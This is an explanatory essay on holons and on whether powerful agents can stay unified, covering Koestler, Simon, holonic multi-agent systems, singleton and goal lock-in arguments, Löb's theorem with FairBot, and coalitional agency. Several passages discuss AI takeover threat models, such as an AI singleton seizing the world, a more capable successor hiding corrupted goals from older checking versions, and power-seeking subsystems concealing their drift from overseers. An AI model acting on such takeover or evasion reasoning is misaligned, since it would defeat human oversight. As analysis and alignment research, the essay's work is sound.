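# Holonic organisation of intelligence: are powerful agents built from self-interested parts?

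## What a holon is, and three claims about parts and wholes

A holon is a system that is a whole with respect to its own parts and also a part of some larger system. A liver cell is a holon because it contains organelles and belongs to a liver. The liver is also a holon, as is the person whose body contains it. A nested arrangement of holons, such as cells within organs within bodies within families, is a holarchy. The novelist Arthur Koestler introduced the word "holon" in *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967). He formed it from the Greek *holos*, whole, and the suffix *-on*, which marks a particle or part.

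Engineers and theorists of artificial agents later took up the idea. The theorists often add the stronger thesis that firms, organisms, minds and learning machines are all nested holons whose parts each pursue their own payoff. People disagree about whether a unified agent can form from such parts, and whether it can last. Some who hold the thesis conclude that no powerful agent can stay unified for long. Others think that the parts bargain with one another, or that they become mere machinery, or that the right incentives can combine their separate pursuits into a single course of action.

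### Koestler's two tendencies

Koestler (1969), in *Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)*, an appendix to his talk at the Alpbach symposium, describes an organism as a hierarchy of semi-autonomous sub-wholes that branch into sub-wholes of a lower order, rather than a heap of elementary parts or a chain of elementary acts. He calls a sub-whole at any level a holon. He applied the term broadly, to organelles, instinctive movements, the sub-routines of a learned skill, phonemes, phrases, individuals, tribes and nations. All of them are stable, and either follow rules or keep a constant structure.

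A holon's rules fix what it may do, and its surroundings guide what it does within those limits. In *Free Will in a Hierarchic Context* (by Koestler, Hartshorne and Rensch), Koestler gives the example of the common spider. It hangs its web from three or more points, depending on the site, but the radial threads always cross the lateral ones at equal angles.

Every holon also has a self-assertive tendency to preserve its individuality as a more or less autonomous whole, and an opposing integrative tendency to function as part of something larger. In social life, Koestler saw self-assertion in competition, tribalism and nationalism, and integration in the bonds that hold together herds, insect colonies and primate groups. An organism or society is in equilibrium when the two tendencies balance. He specified that this balance is between a part and the whole that controls it, not between a part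 and its neighbours.

The balance can fail in either direction. Under too much stress, or when the whole loses its power to coordinate, an over-excited part, such as an organ, a fixed idea, a person or a faction, may escape control and assert itself at the whole's expense. The whole can also erode the autonomy of its parts, a disorder Koestler associated with the psychology of crowds. He added that "the egotism of the social holon feeds on the altruism of its members". That remark fits poorly with the later picture of wholes composed of self-interested parts, because on Koestler's account a group can be single-mindedly aggressive because its members have largely stopped asserting themselves.

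Stark (2016), in *Anti-reductionism at the Confluence of Philosophy and Science*, argued that serious scientists, especially biologists, took Koestler's scientific work seriously, although his allies never agreed on one formulation of what they opposed to reductionism. Others were curt, including the zoologist David Newth, who reviewed the Alpbach proceedings in *New Scientist* under the title "A Critique of the Koestler Clique". The list is closer to a vocabulary than to a theory, because it contains no measure of either tendency and no way to predict which will prevail. Koestler also found an analogous polarity in the cohesive and separative forces of stable inorganic systems, from atoms to galaxies. If an atom can show something like self-assertion, then self-assertion need not involve having an interest in anything and may amount to no more than holding together.

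### Simon's watchmakers

According to Citizendium, an online encyclopedia, Koestler arrived at the holon partly through a parable by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have about 1,000 parts. Customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on. Each watch takes him 111 assemblies (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the final one).

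Now suppose a 1% chance of interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus gets through 1,000 parts without a break about 44 times in a million attempts, while Hora gets through ten parts about nine times in ten. Simon combined three ratios:

- Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies per watch.
- Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption (100 parts on average, against five).
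- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he completes.

Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long.

The estimate is about twice too high. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a computer systems course at MIT, gave the exact calculation and credited the method to Tom Leighton. Let p be the chance of interruption. Adding one more part takes 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have all the earlier parts in place. If S(k) is the expected number of placements needed to finish k parts, then S(k) = (S(k − 1) + 1)/(1 − p), starting from S(0) = 0. The series sums to:

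S(k) = ((1 − p)^−k − 1) / p

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs an average of 2,316,257 placements to finish a watch. Hora needs an average of 10.57 for each of his 111 assemblies, or about 1,174 in total, which gives him an advantage of a little under 2,000-fold. Saltzer traced Simon's error to the ratio of lost work, where Simon should have counted the parts lost per assembly instead of per interruption. Most of Hora's attempts succeed, so his average attempt uses nearly ten placements, not five, which halves the advantage Simon calculated.

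Simon warned against taking the number literally for biological evolution. His broader point was that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are along the way. The expected time grows exponentially with the number of parts if there are none, but only roughly with the number of levels if subassemblies are the same size at every level. He made the same point about problem-solving, using the example of a safe that has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar with no clues would need about fifty billion billion tries on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicks at its correct setting.

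Simon was explicit that none of this involves purpose. Complex forms can arise from simple ones by purely random processes, and the stable forms are the ones that remain. Ten gears that hold together on the bench have no interests, yet the finished watch is a fully unified mechanism. So the parable gives a good reason to expect complex things to have stable parts, but no reason to expect those parts to have interests.

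The same goes for Simon's other main idea, near-decomposability. A system is nearly decomposable when interactions within its subsystems are much stronger than interactions between them. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently, and in the long run it depends only on the others' aggregate behaviour. Simon's example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided by thin partitions into cubicles. After some hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but temperatures take days to even out between rooms. The rooms count as real parts because heat flows much faster within them than between them, and this physical test doesn't require a room to have a goal.

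Even the modest claim that complex systems have a nested structure has exceptions. Saltzer listed the weather and the early World Wide Web. He also pointed out that hierarchy is useful for delegation as well as stability. Whoever manages the internet names ending in "edu" can let MIT assign those ending in "mit.edu", and MIT can delegate further in the same way, so every machine gets a unique name without one central office assigning them all. Delegation bears more directly on the dispute than stability does, because the person who takes over a task may have different aims from the person who delegated it.

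### Holonic multi-agent systems

*Holonic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gerber, Siekmann and Vierke, 1999) applies Koestler's idea to software agents, which perceive their surroundings and act with some autonomy. In a holonic system, several agents give up part of that autonomy and merge into a larger agent that looks from outside like a single agent. The members commit to at least one common goal and accept limits on what they may do and whom they may communicate with. They keep their private goals, provided these do not contradict the goals of the whole, and they remain free to leave.

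The members of a holon can give up varying amounts of autonomy. In the loosest design they keep all of it, and "holon" is just a name for their cooperation. In the tightest, the members terminate and a new agent with their combined abilities replaces them. Gerber and colleagues preferred an intermediate design, in which a head represents the group to outsiders, allocates its resources and can admit or remove members.

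Their main example was TeleTruck, a system for managing a haulage fleet. Its agents represent drivers, trucks, trailers, chassis and containers. To carry out a set of deliveries, the agents for the necessary units merge into a vehicle holon under a planning agent. Merging is worthwhile because a driver, a chassis and a container can do together what none of them can do alone. The vehicle holons and the agents for idle units make up a company holon, and only its head deals with other companies.

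Gerber and colleagues also proved that for any group of agents in a shared environment, one can construct a single agent that reproduces the group's behaviour exactly. Its state is the list of the members' states, and its action is the list of their actions. The construction ignores the members' goals, so enemies can be described as one agent in this sense as easily as partners can. *Hierarchical Agency*, from the AI alignment literature, sets a harder standard. It calls for a formalism in which parts and wholes are the same type of object and that type represents intentions. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would fail this standard because a contract is not an agent.

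Engineers can build holons with or without self-interested members. In what Gerber and colleagues called a cooperative setting, the members have no utility of their own and try to maximise the group's. In a non-cooperative setting, each member tries to maximise its own local utility, and the system needs some form of payment between members. Gerber and colleagues conceded that self-interested members might seem to contradict the requirement of a common goal, but replied that members can share an overall goal and still conflict over lesser ones. TeleTruck is cooperative within a company and competitive between companies.

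### Local utility, expected utility and unity

The rest of the dispute depends on two terms, world utility and local utility, which a small restaurant can illustrate. World utility measures how well the whole system does. The restaurant's owner cares about profit, so its world utility is profit. Local utility is the payoff that a part's behaviour tends to increase. For a waiter who lives mostly on tips, it is the tips he earns. He has learned that a free dessert makes guests generous. If a dessert costs the restaurant $5 and adds $3 to his tip, giving it away raises his local utility but lowers the restaurant's profit.

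An expected utility maximiser is an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value under one fixed utility function. Say the owner is deciding whether to open on Mondays. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a busy night, which would make $900, and a 70% chance of a quiet night, which would lose $300. The expected value of opening is 0.3 × 900 − 0.7 × 300 = $60. Staying closed brings in nothing, so she opens. If she decided everything this way, always by profit, she would be an expected utility maximiser.

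An agent is unitary if a single set of goals explains its behaviour, with no reference to conflict among its parts. The restaurant does not meet this definition, because an observer who knew only that it sought profit could predict its opening hours but not explain its desserts. To explain them, the observer has to treat the waiter as a subagent, meaning a part that is itself usefully described as having goals.

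Now suppose the owner bans tips and gives the waiter a share of the profit. The waiter still pursues his own income, but the free desserts stop, and profit again explains what the restaurant does. A whole can therefore be unified in this sense even when its parts have their own payoffs. Unity is also a weaker condition than expected utility maximisation, since an owner who reasons badly about probabilities can still run a restaurant that consistently pursues one goal.

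### Three claims

The case against unified agents contains three claims that are easy to run together:

- Capable systems have parts.
- Those parts pursue local utilities.
- Therefore no unitary agent can form.

Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) makes all three claims. A singleton is a single highest-level decision-maker with effective control over its whole domain. The essay argues that specialisation creates sub-agencies whose practical incentives clash even when they agree on ultimate values, and that any would-be singleton therefore loses its coherence.

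Simon's work supports only the claim about parts. The claim that parts have local utilities also needs a criterion for when a part has interests, and evidence that cells, employees or pieces of a trained network meet it. The claim of disunity further requires that these utilities conflict in ways that matter to the whole, and that no design, selection pressure or incentive scheme can contain the conflict. The waiter on a profit share is a small counterexample to inferring disunity from local utilities alone. It does not show that a similar arrangement is possible for a state or a superintelligent machine, which is the scale that concerns Palladium.

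The conclusion could also mean either that a unified agent cannot form or that one cannot last. Koestler's runaway part fits the second reading, since it breaks out of a whole that already existed. A unified agent that held together for a century and then split would refute the first claim but support the second. A unified agent could also form and hold together but still lose to less centralised rivals. *Is Endogenous Exploration Sufficient* (2026) supposes that better technology removes the difficulty of coordinating, then asks whether a fully centralised singleton could generate for itself the exploration and information that decentralised systems get as a matter of course. It treats the answer as very important to how powerful and how common singletons will be in the long run.

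There are four positions on the three claims. On the no-unity view, which is Palladium's, all three are true. On the coalition view, capable agents have parts with local utilities, and realistic agents are coalitions of bargaining subagents, but the conclusion is weaker because a unitary agent remains as a limiting case. On the convergence view, capable agents have parts that may begin with local utilities, but the conclusion is false because optimisation turns these subagents into mere components of a unitary agent. On the aligned-incentives view, capable agents have parts with local utilities, but the conclusion is false because parts that keep pursuing their own payoffs can still form a whole that acts as one, if someone or something has arranged the incentives correctly.

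## The view that no powerful agent can stay unified

Wolf Tivy wrote his essay in Palladium against an assumption he found throughout AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The assumption is that an AI able to improve its own design could become one coherent agent, take over the world and impose a single set of values on it forever. Such an agent would have to keep its original goals as it grew, and it would have to remain one agent instead of splitting into factions. Tivy thinks that no mind, state or machine can do either. His argument has four premises:

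- An agent that succeeds changes the world, and the changes make its own concepts obsolete.
- Uncertainty and specialisation force a large agent to create subagents.
- The practical incentives of these subagents conflict, even if they share the same ultimate values.
- Outside threats are what hold subagents together, so an agent that has beaten all its rivals fragments.

### What a singleton requires

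Tivy took the word "singleton" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose concept is looser than the one Tivy attacks. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) requires only that the top-level decision-maker control its domain and be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, internal or external. A world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a democratic world republic whose citizens want entirely different things could qualify. Even a moral code could, if its followers favoured one another and could detect violators, because holdouts would then have a selfish reason to adopt it. In an earlier email, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind".

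Tivy holds that a stable singleton must first unify itself. Bostrom's definition doesn't require this, so a world government could contain rival factions and still be a singleton. Tivy therefore has to show that the factions would eventually deprive the top level of its control.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He based this partly on the long historical trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and multinational organisations. He also expected surveillance and reliable lie detection to make some singletons easier to form, and cryptography to make some harder. The historical trend is weak evidence against Tivy, because every group in it had rivals and Tivy's prediction is about what happens to an agent that has none.

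### Obsolete concepts and goal lock-in

Tivy's example of an obsolete concept is liberty. He argues that Americans in the eighteenth century had a clear idea of it, and that the idea's success helped produce a society in which it is ambiguous or even harmful. He thinks the same applies to every value system, because each is a simplified model that people learned from the world as it was, and they eventually encounter something the model can't describe. People cope by letting their values change, but an AI that governed the world on their behalf could not do the same without abandoning its purpose.

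*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 forum essay, adds that keeping an old goal takes a lot of effort. Its example is a superintelligence that wants only to make paperclips. As its understanding of physics improved, it would have to keep translating between its new picture of reality and a human-scale notion of bent wire. A rival that wanted only more intelligence or power would not have to do this, and might outcompete it.

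An agent can change its concepts without losing its goal. People who learned that heat is the motion of molecules went on wanting warm houses. Liberty is a harder case, but its history involves more than conceptual change, because the people who held the value died and others took it over. An agent that doesn't die doesn't need to pass its values on to successors.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman develop this kind of reply in *AGI and Lock-in*, arguing that digital copying and error correction could preserve an AI's goals for very long periods. One definition collected in *What is lock-in?* is that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's own definition, which uses Bostrom's term "singleton", is that an AI singleton's values are locked in if they do not change.

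A made-up example shows how powerful error correction is. Suppose it takes a billion bits to write down a goal, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about 1,000 errors in its first year. Suppose instead that the agent keeps seven copies, compares them once a year and restores every bit to the majority value. It loses a bit only if at least four of the seven copies of that bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of about 35 × (10^−6)^4, or 3.5 × 10^−23. Over a billion bits and a million years, the chance of any lasting error is about one in 29 million. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. A software fault or an enemy that reached all seven at once would defeat the error correction.

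This protects the text of a goal, but Tivy is worried about its meaning. The agent could also store a complete copy of the mind that first held the goal, then wake a fresh copy to judge each new kind of case. The copy's values would not have drifted, but it might not understand the question, and teaching it enough to understand might change what it valued. So copying works very well against decay and the turnover of generations, but only partly against obsolescence.

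Some people who take lock-in seriously have acknowledged how little support the idea had. The blog Cold Takes ran a series arguing that this could be the most important century in history, and its post *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the case. The author called his main discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and said that it was supported only by informal notes by Riedel, with no in-depth technical report.

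### Subagents with conflicting incentives

Tivy argues that uncertainty and specialisation each force a large agent to divide. To illustrate uncertainty, he imagines a superintelligence choosing between something like industrial machinery and self-replicating nanotechnology. He doubts that it could decide without building both and comparing them, and the two systems would then compete for space and resources. His examples of specialisation are intelligence agencies, branches of the military, profit-driven industries and powerful cities, which all have their own politics.

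But an agent can test alternatives without giving any of them a stake in the result. A farmer who plants two varieties of wheat in neighbouring fields tests both under real conditions, and neither variety can act to get more land. Problems arise when the people who run a trial benefit from its continuing. Human institutions can hardly avoid this, because their staff have careers. A designer of artificial agents may be able to avoid it, as in the cooperative holons that Gerber and colleagues described, whose members have no utility of their own. Bostrom suggested that a machine singleton might deliberately use evolutionary algorithms to increase its internal diversity if that served its goals.

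Tivy's claim that incentives clash "even if they all agree on ultimate values" needs more care. If several agents rank all outcomes by the same utility function, U, and follow the joint plan that maximises U, no agent can raise U by changing only its own action. None of them therefore has a reason to depart from the plan.

Agents with shared values may still fail to find that plan. Two data centres with the same goal can have different information, or can each start on a plan that only works if the other joins in. Better communication reduces these failures. The agencies on Tivy's list have a different problem. Their budgets and survival depend on something other than U, so each has a local utility that differs from the good of the whole, like the waiter who gave away desserts or company divisions that fight over budgets. Tivy needs to explain why every large system must reward its parts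 for something other than the success of the whole, even when a designer chooses what the parts want.

He comes closest with a dilemma for a superintelligent dictator. If the dictator delegates, his subordinates gradually learn to evade him. If he makes all the decisions himself, the conflict moves into his own mind and he loses his coherence. The second half is weak, because a person can weigh opposing plans without being in conflict with herself, as the restaurant owner did when she considered opening on Mondays. The first half is a real difficulty, and it depends on whether an overseer can keep up with the agents it oversees.

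### An agent without rivals

Tivy argues that "taking over the world is fatal" because once an agent has no outside enemies, its factions have only one another to fear. He says each faction then tries to gain sovereignty at the others' expense. This leads to competition and sometimes war, which destroys any value that doesn't help to win it.

However, a faction has reason to stay whenever it would lose more than it would gain by breaking away. A hostile army at the border gives it more to lose by leaving, but so does reliable policing. Bostrom thought that a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challengers from emerging. His self-enforcing moral code also works without an external enemy, because anyone who drops it loses the favour of everyone who keeps it.

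Tivy replies that factions capture the bodies that are supposed to restrain them, and human history gives him plenty of examples. He also says that there is no evidence for the opposite view, and indeed nobody can point to a large agent whose values have stayed fixed for centuries. But his examples all involve creatures that die, can't copy themselves and can't inspect one another's reasoning. We would expect the same record whether lasting unity is impossible for every agent or only for creatures like these. Tivy turns to mathematics to argue that even machines that can read each other's code can't stay unified.

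### Why a reasoner cannot vouch for its own proofs

Tivy suggests that no consistent system of calculation can fully model its own consequences. He cites Gödel's incompleteness theorems, Löb's theorem, Tarski's undefinability theorem and the halting problem as support, which he calls suggestive but not conclusive. Löb's theorem matters most here because it limits how far a reasoner can trust another reasoner of the same kind.

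Let T be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules in which a machine can check every proof) that contains ordinary arithmetic. Proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so T can express statements about what T proves. Write □P for "T proves P". To show that its own proofs are reliable, T would have to prove "if □P, then P" for every statement P.

T cannot do so even for the statement 0 = 1. T proves that 0 = 1 is false. If it also proved "if □(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in T, which means that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

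Löb's theorem extends the problem to every statement. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T already proves P. The proof uses Gödel's methods to construct a self-referential sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P".

1. Assume that T proves "if □P, then P".
2. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves "if □L, then P", because that is what L says. T also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. Putting these together, T proves P.
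3. T can follow the reasoning in step 2, so it proves "if □L, then □P".
4. With the assumption in step 1, T therefore proves "if □L, then P".
5. That statement is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. T can check this proof, so it proves □L. By step 4, it proves P.

So T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for a statement S that it can already prove. It therefore cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true.

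Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this is a problem for a self-improving AI. Suppose an AI acts only when it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster, better-informed successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. It can't predict what the successor will do, since otherwise it would hardly need one, but it knows that the successor will take an action only if T proves the action safe. To conclude that the action is safe, the AI must infer "it is safe" from "T proves that it is safe". By Löb's theorem, it can make that inference only for actions that T already proves safe. It would therefore have to check the successor's possible actions one by one, which would remove the advantage of having a successor. The AI has the same difficulty trusting its future self.

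The AI could reason in a stronger system, T plus the assumption that T is sound, and then approve a successor that uses plain T. But that successor would have a weaker system than its builder, and could not approve another AI that uses T. Adding more levels only postpones the problem. An AI that starts ten levels above T can approve a line of ten successors, each one level weaker than the last, and then the line ends.

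### Programs that cooperate by proof

The same theorem can also help agents trust each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets one more point by defecting, so two players who care only about their own points both defect and get 1 each.

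Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code before they choose. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect over a trivial difference in code. Mihály Bárász and colleagues (2014) studied a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove in T that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Let P be the statement that both cooperate. If T proves P, then it proves that each program cooperates, so each FairBot finds the proof it was looking for and cooperates, which makes P true. T can prove this implication, "if □P, then P", so by Löb's theorem T proves P. Both programs therefore find their proofs and cooperate. An unconditional defector gains nothing against FairBot, because a sound system contains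 no proof that the defector will cooperate.

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate with everyone, although a shrewder player would exploit them. PrudentBot, from the same work, therefore also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. T can't prove this even about FairBot. FairBot defects in that case only because T has no proof of the false statement that the defector cooperates, and T can't prove that it has no such proof without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore runs this second test in a slightly stronger system that assumes T is consistent. Gödel's limit still applies, but this one extra assumption is enough for the test to work.

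As described, these programs might search for a proof forever. Andrew Critch later showed that the result also holds for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, if the limit is high enough.

Tivy's own example of a scheme that self-reference defeats is two AIs that read each other's code and each prove that the other will cooperate. Bárász and colleagues had designed such a pair nine years before his essay, with Löb's theorem as their main tool, which undercuts the way he uses the mathematics. However, their design requires a guarantee that the code each program reads is the code its opponent will run, and it is much harder to prove things about large neural networks than about short programs. FairBots also keep their separate payoffs, so they show how two data centres might avoid a fight, but not how either could preserve its goals through redesign.

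### What a missing proof implies

T may be sound even if it can't prove that it is. Standard arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, yet very few mathematicians suspect that it is inconsistent. Similarly, no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can see that a program that counts down from ten will stop. These theorems rule out certain general guarantees, but they don't imply that a particular agent will change its goals or break apart. An agent can have excellent reasons to trust a successor without a proof.

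Tivy's argument is stronger when he points to the record of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky spent about twenty years looking without success for designs with provably stable values. That failure is some evidence that the problem is very hard, but weaker evidence that it has no solution.

The lack of proof matters more the longer an agent has to last. Suppose each redesign carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of corrupting the agent's goals. The chance that the goals are still intact is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, after 1,000 redesigns, and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. A proof of safety at every step would bring the risk close to zero. Without one, the agent has to detect bad changes and reverse them, for instance by testing each new version against stored copies of older ones. This works as long as the older versions can recognise that something has gone wrong,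 but a much more capable successor might hide it from them.

### Whether dominant powers decay

Online debates about AI in 2025 and 2026 produced two further arguments against lasting unity, both based on selection rather than logic. One concerns dominant powers. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* criticises the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence can have almost any goal. It accepts that a superintelligence devoted to paperclips is logically possible, but denies that one would be likely to survive competition. It calls lock-in by a singleton the strongest opposing argument, since an agent with a stupid goal might need to win only once to end the competition.

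The essay answers that a singleton still has to work hard to keep its position. It must watch for new threats, repair itself, manage its territory and police its own descendants, and greater intelligence helps with all of these tasks. The forum debate made the same argument using historical examples. Rome, the Mongol Khanate and the British Empire each dominated a smaller world, but none escaped the pressure to keep adapting, and when the British Empire weakened and dissolved, its former parts went on competing. A future singleton would likewise either keep becoming more intelligent or stagnate and break up, with selection resuming among the pieces.

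Only the second outcome supports the no-unity view. A singleton that kept growing more intelligent might change its goals beyond recognition and still be one agent. The empires are also poor evidence for Tivy's mechanism, because they had foreign rivals throughout, which on his account should have helped to hold them together. Selection among the fragments might not favour intelligence, either. One commenter on the essay pointed to ants and suggested that where copying takes almost no resources, swarms of simple agents that mutate quickly could outcompete very clever ones.

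The essay describes evidence that would count against its view, such as a finding that increasingly capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world. It also concedes that this view would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a crude goal before any selection pressure could act.

### Selection for power-seeking inside a system

The other argument concerns what happens inside a system. It grew out of a conversation between Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and an AI safety researcher who goes by the name plex. *2025-10-20 Conversation with plex* (plex and Tang, 2025), later posted to forums as *Symbiogenesis vs. Convergent Consequentialism*, discusses whether a community of many cooperating agents could remain stable. plex doubted it, arguing that even if nobody plans it, money and influence flow to whichever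 subsystems compete hardest for them, and those subsystems use what they gain to compete harder.

A small advantage in growth can be enough for one part to take over a system. If a power-seeking department starts with 1% of the resources and grows 5% faster than the rest in each budget round, it has more than half after 95 rounds. If audits slow its growth by more than that 5% each round, its share shrinks instead. Competitive pressure therefore changes only what the system doesn't hold in place strongly enough. plex thought that holding things in place would be difficult, because it is much easier to hide how far one has moved towards ruthless competition than to detect it.

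Rules alone might not help. plex gave an example from Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run ships where humans live in comfort. If the Minds were competing for power, those that used the fewest resources on their humans would win in the long run. If a rule required every ship to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would end up meeting it in whatever way used the fewest resources. plex compared this kind of local failure to a cancer, which can look harmless at each step and still ruin the whole.

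Tang proposed instead to build up from small communities, each with an AI steward that cares only about that community, and to settle conflicts at the next level up. Tang argued that limited systems could become the norm in the same way as substitutes for Freon. The Montreal Protocol set a deadline for phasing out Freon before substitutes were commercially ready, which pushed companies to develop them. Tang has also suggested that a slower community can shape a faster one, as wheat arguably domesticated farmers. plex replied that unlimited AI systems would be far more profitable than limited ones, and that no technology of comparable economic and strategic importance had ever been held back.

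Both plex and Tivy think that competition among the parts undermines the whole, but they draw opposite conclusions. Tivy finds disunity reassuring because it means no single arbitrary goal can control the future. He thinks the process that produced humans and their values will continue, and he is willing to trust it, though he expects AI to cause human extinction if it works. plex thinks the same competition would crush humanity, and wants a stable system at the top that punishes defectors and leaves room for variety beneath it. plex's model is the Minds of the Culture, which have merged their values closely enough to unite against any Mind that turns cruel. plex calls them a kind of singleton.

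plex's own argument also applies to that remedy. A body that punishes defectors has departments and budgets too, so selection could favour its most power-seeking parts unless something holds them in check. plex hopes for a theory of alignment that remains valid as systems become more powerful. In a comment after the conversation, plex still expected that the world would need such a theory before it had strong AI agents. Tang hoped to learn something sooner from simulations, including one in which "Clips" try to turn everything into paperclips and "Cogs" try to stop them. plex thought such experiments useful but limited, because agents in a toy world differ from highly capable ones that know they can defeat their overseers.

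## The view that agents are coalitions of bargaining parts

People who hold the coalition view agree with Tivy that a capable agent contains parts with conflicting goals. They expect these parts to bargain, so that conflict shapes the agent without breaking it up. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave an early version of this view in *The Society of Mind* (1986), which describes the mind as many small processes. When a child plays with blocks, one process aims to build towers and another aims to knock them down. Both belong to a larger process for playing, which competes with the processes for eating and sleeping. If the building and wrecking processes conflict for too long, the playing process weakens and another, such as hunger, takes over.

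Minsky made the smallest processes in his theory mindless because he wanted to explain how intelligence could come from parts that have none. Later writers gave the parts goals and eventually strategies.

One argument for subagents starts from coherence theorems, which show, roughly, that an agent either behaves as if it maximised some utility function or wastes resources. *Why Subagents?*, an online essay, looks at how the theorems handle incomplete preferences, in which an agent prefers neither of two situations to the other. A committee whose members must all consent to any change has incomplete preferences. Suppose one part of a person cares only about pay and another only about holidays. Job A pays $50,000 with 30 days off, and job B pays $60,000 with 20. The first part vetoes any move from B to A, and the second vetoes any move from A to B. If the person were indifferent between the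 jobs, a $1,000 raise in job A would tempt her away from B, but the first part would still veto the move. So no single utility function describes her. Yet nobody can lead her through a series of trades that leaves her worse off, since every trade she accepts benefits one part and harms neither. The drawback is that she stays in whichever job she started in.

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit calls for a theory that treats parts and wholes as the same type of object and can describe conflict between levels, such as a whole that gains agency by reducing that of its parts, or a corporation that tries to make its employees more loyal. He compares the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood a piece of it and few people suspected that mathematics could unify what they knew. He also distinguishes being a whole from being powerful,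 since a university's tea appreciation society is a whole made of students, any one of whom may be far more capable than the society.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the coalition view in *Coalitional agency* (2024). He had previously argued that as AIs became more intelligent, their goals would become simpler and more systematic, until they cared only about filling the universe with some trivial pattern. In the 2024 piece, he treated that outcome as a limiting case that arises only if the drive to systematise has arbitrarily strong bargaining power.

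### Why an agent might need parts that disagree

Ngo's example of a goal that outlives its concepts is a medieval believer who wants above all to get his soul into heaven. If he learns enough to conclude that neither souls nor heaven exist, he can drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive. He can also keep it unchanged, but then he has to act on an increasingly convoluted story about what would matter if God existed after all. Tivy used the example of liberty to argue that goals cannot survive this kind of change. Ngo concludes, more mildly, that old goals negotiate over how they will change. Goals that secured influence early may keep it even when newer parts of the mind are much cleverer, just as childhood goals still affect adults.

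He also thinks that an agent that must form new concepts needs parts that can object to a plan without sharing the concepts behind it. An agent builds its beliefs and goals from the same concepts, so a bad concept can corrupt both a plan and the agent's assessment of it. Suppose a company's strategists invent a measure of customer engagement and propose giving the product away to maximise it. The plan scores very well on their measure, but a finance department that doesn't understand engagement can still see that the company will run out of money. It can stop the plan only if its authority doesn't depend on persuading the strategists in their own terms.

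This supports independent checks more clearly than it supports bargaining. A rule setting a minimum cash balance would also have stopped the plan, and a rule has no goals. A part with goals is more useful when nobody can write the rule in advance, because it can look for unforeseen problems, but it will also obstruct good ideas it doesn't understand. Cole Wyeth, whose criticism belongs with the convergence view, disputes that hard problems require subagents.

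### Whether selection favours coalitions

Ivan Vendrov gives an evolutionary reason to expect coalitions. He points out that ants, termites and other highly social insects make up about 2% of insect species but most insect biomass, although an ant can hardly plan. Humans can plan, but he attributes their dominance mainly to cooperation, since language, mathematics and science took millions of people many generations to develop. In a comment on *Coalitional agency*, he extends the argument to nested agents, arguing that evolution selects for building coalitions at the higher levels and for joining them at the lower ones. His examples are the Persian and Roman empires, which often gave local communities firmer guarantees for their religions and customs than they could have expected alone, though only if they surrendered.

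Vendrov expects the tendency to grow stronger with intelligence, because well-coordinated coalitions could detect power-seekers early and destroy them. plex expects the reverse, because a drift towards ruthlessness is easier to hide than to detect.

Joining a coalition can also help a lineage spread without serving the interests of its members. Vendrov tentatively compared joining to domestication, which made cattle one of the most abundant large mammals on Earth but left farmers to decide when they breed and die. Selection for joining might therefore produce obedient components as readily as bargaining partners.

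### Three assumptions about goals

Ngo's framework rests on three assumptions:

- An agent's goals are subagents that pursue their own interests and understand their situation well enough to protect themselves.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how the others change.
- Outside incentives do not dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

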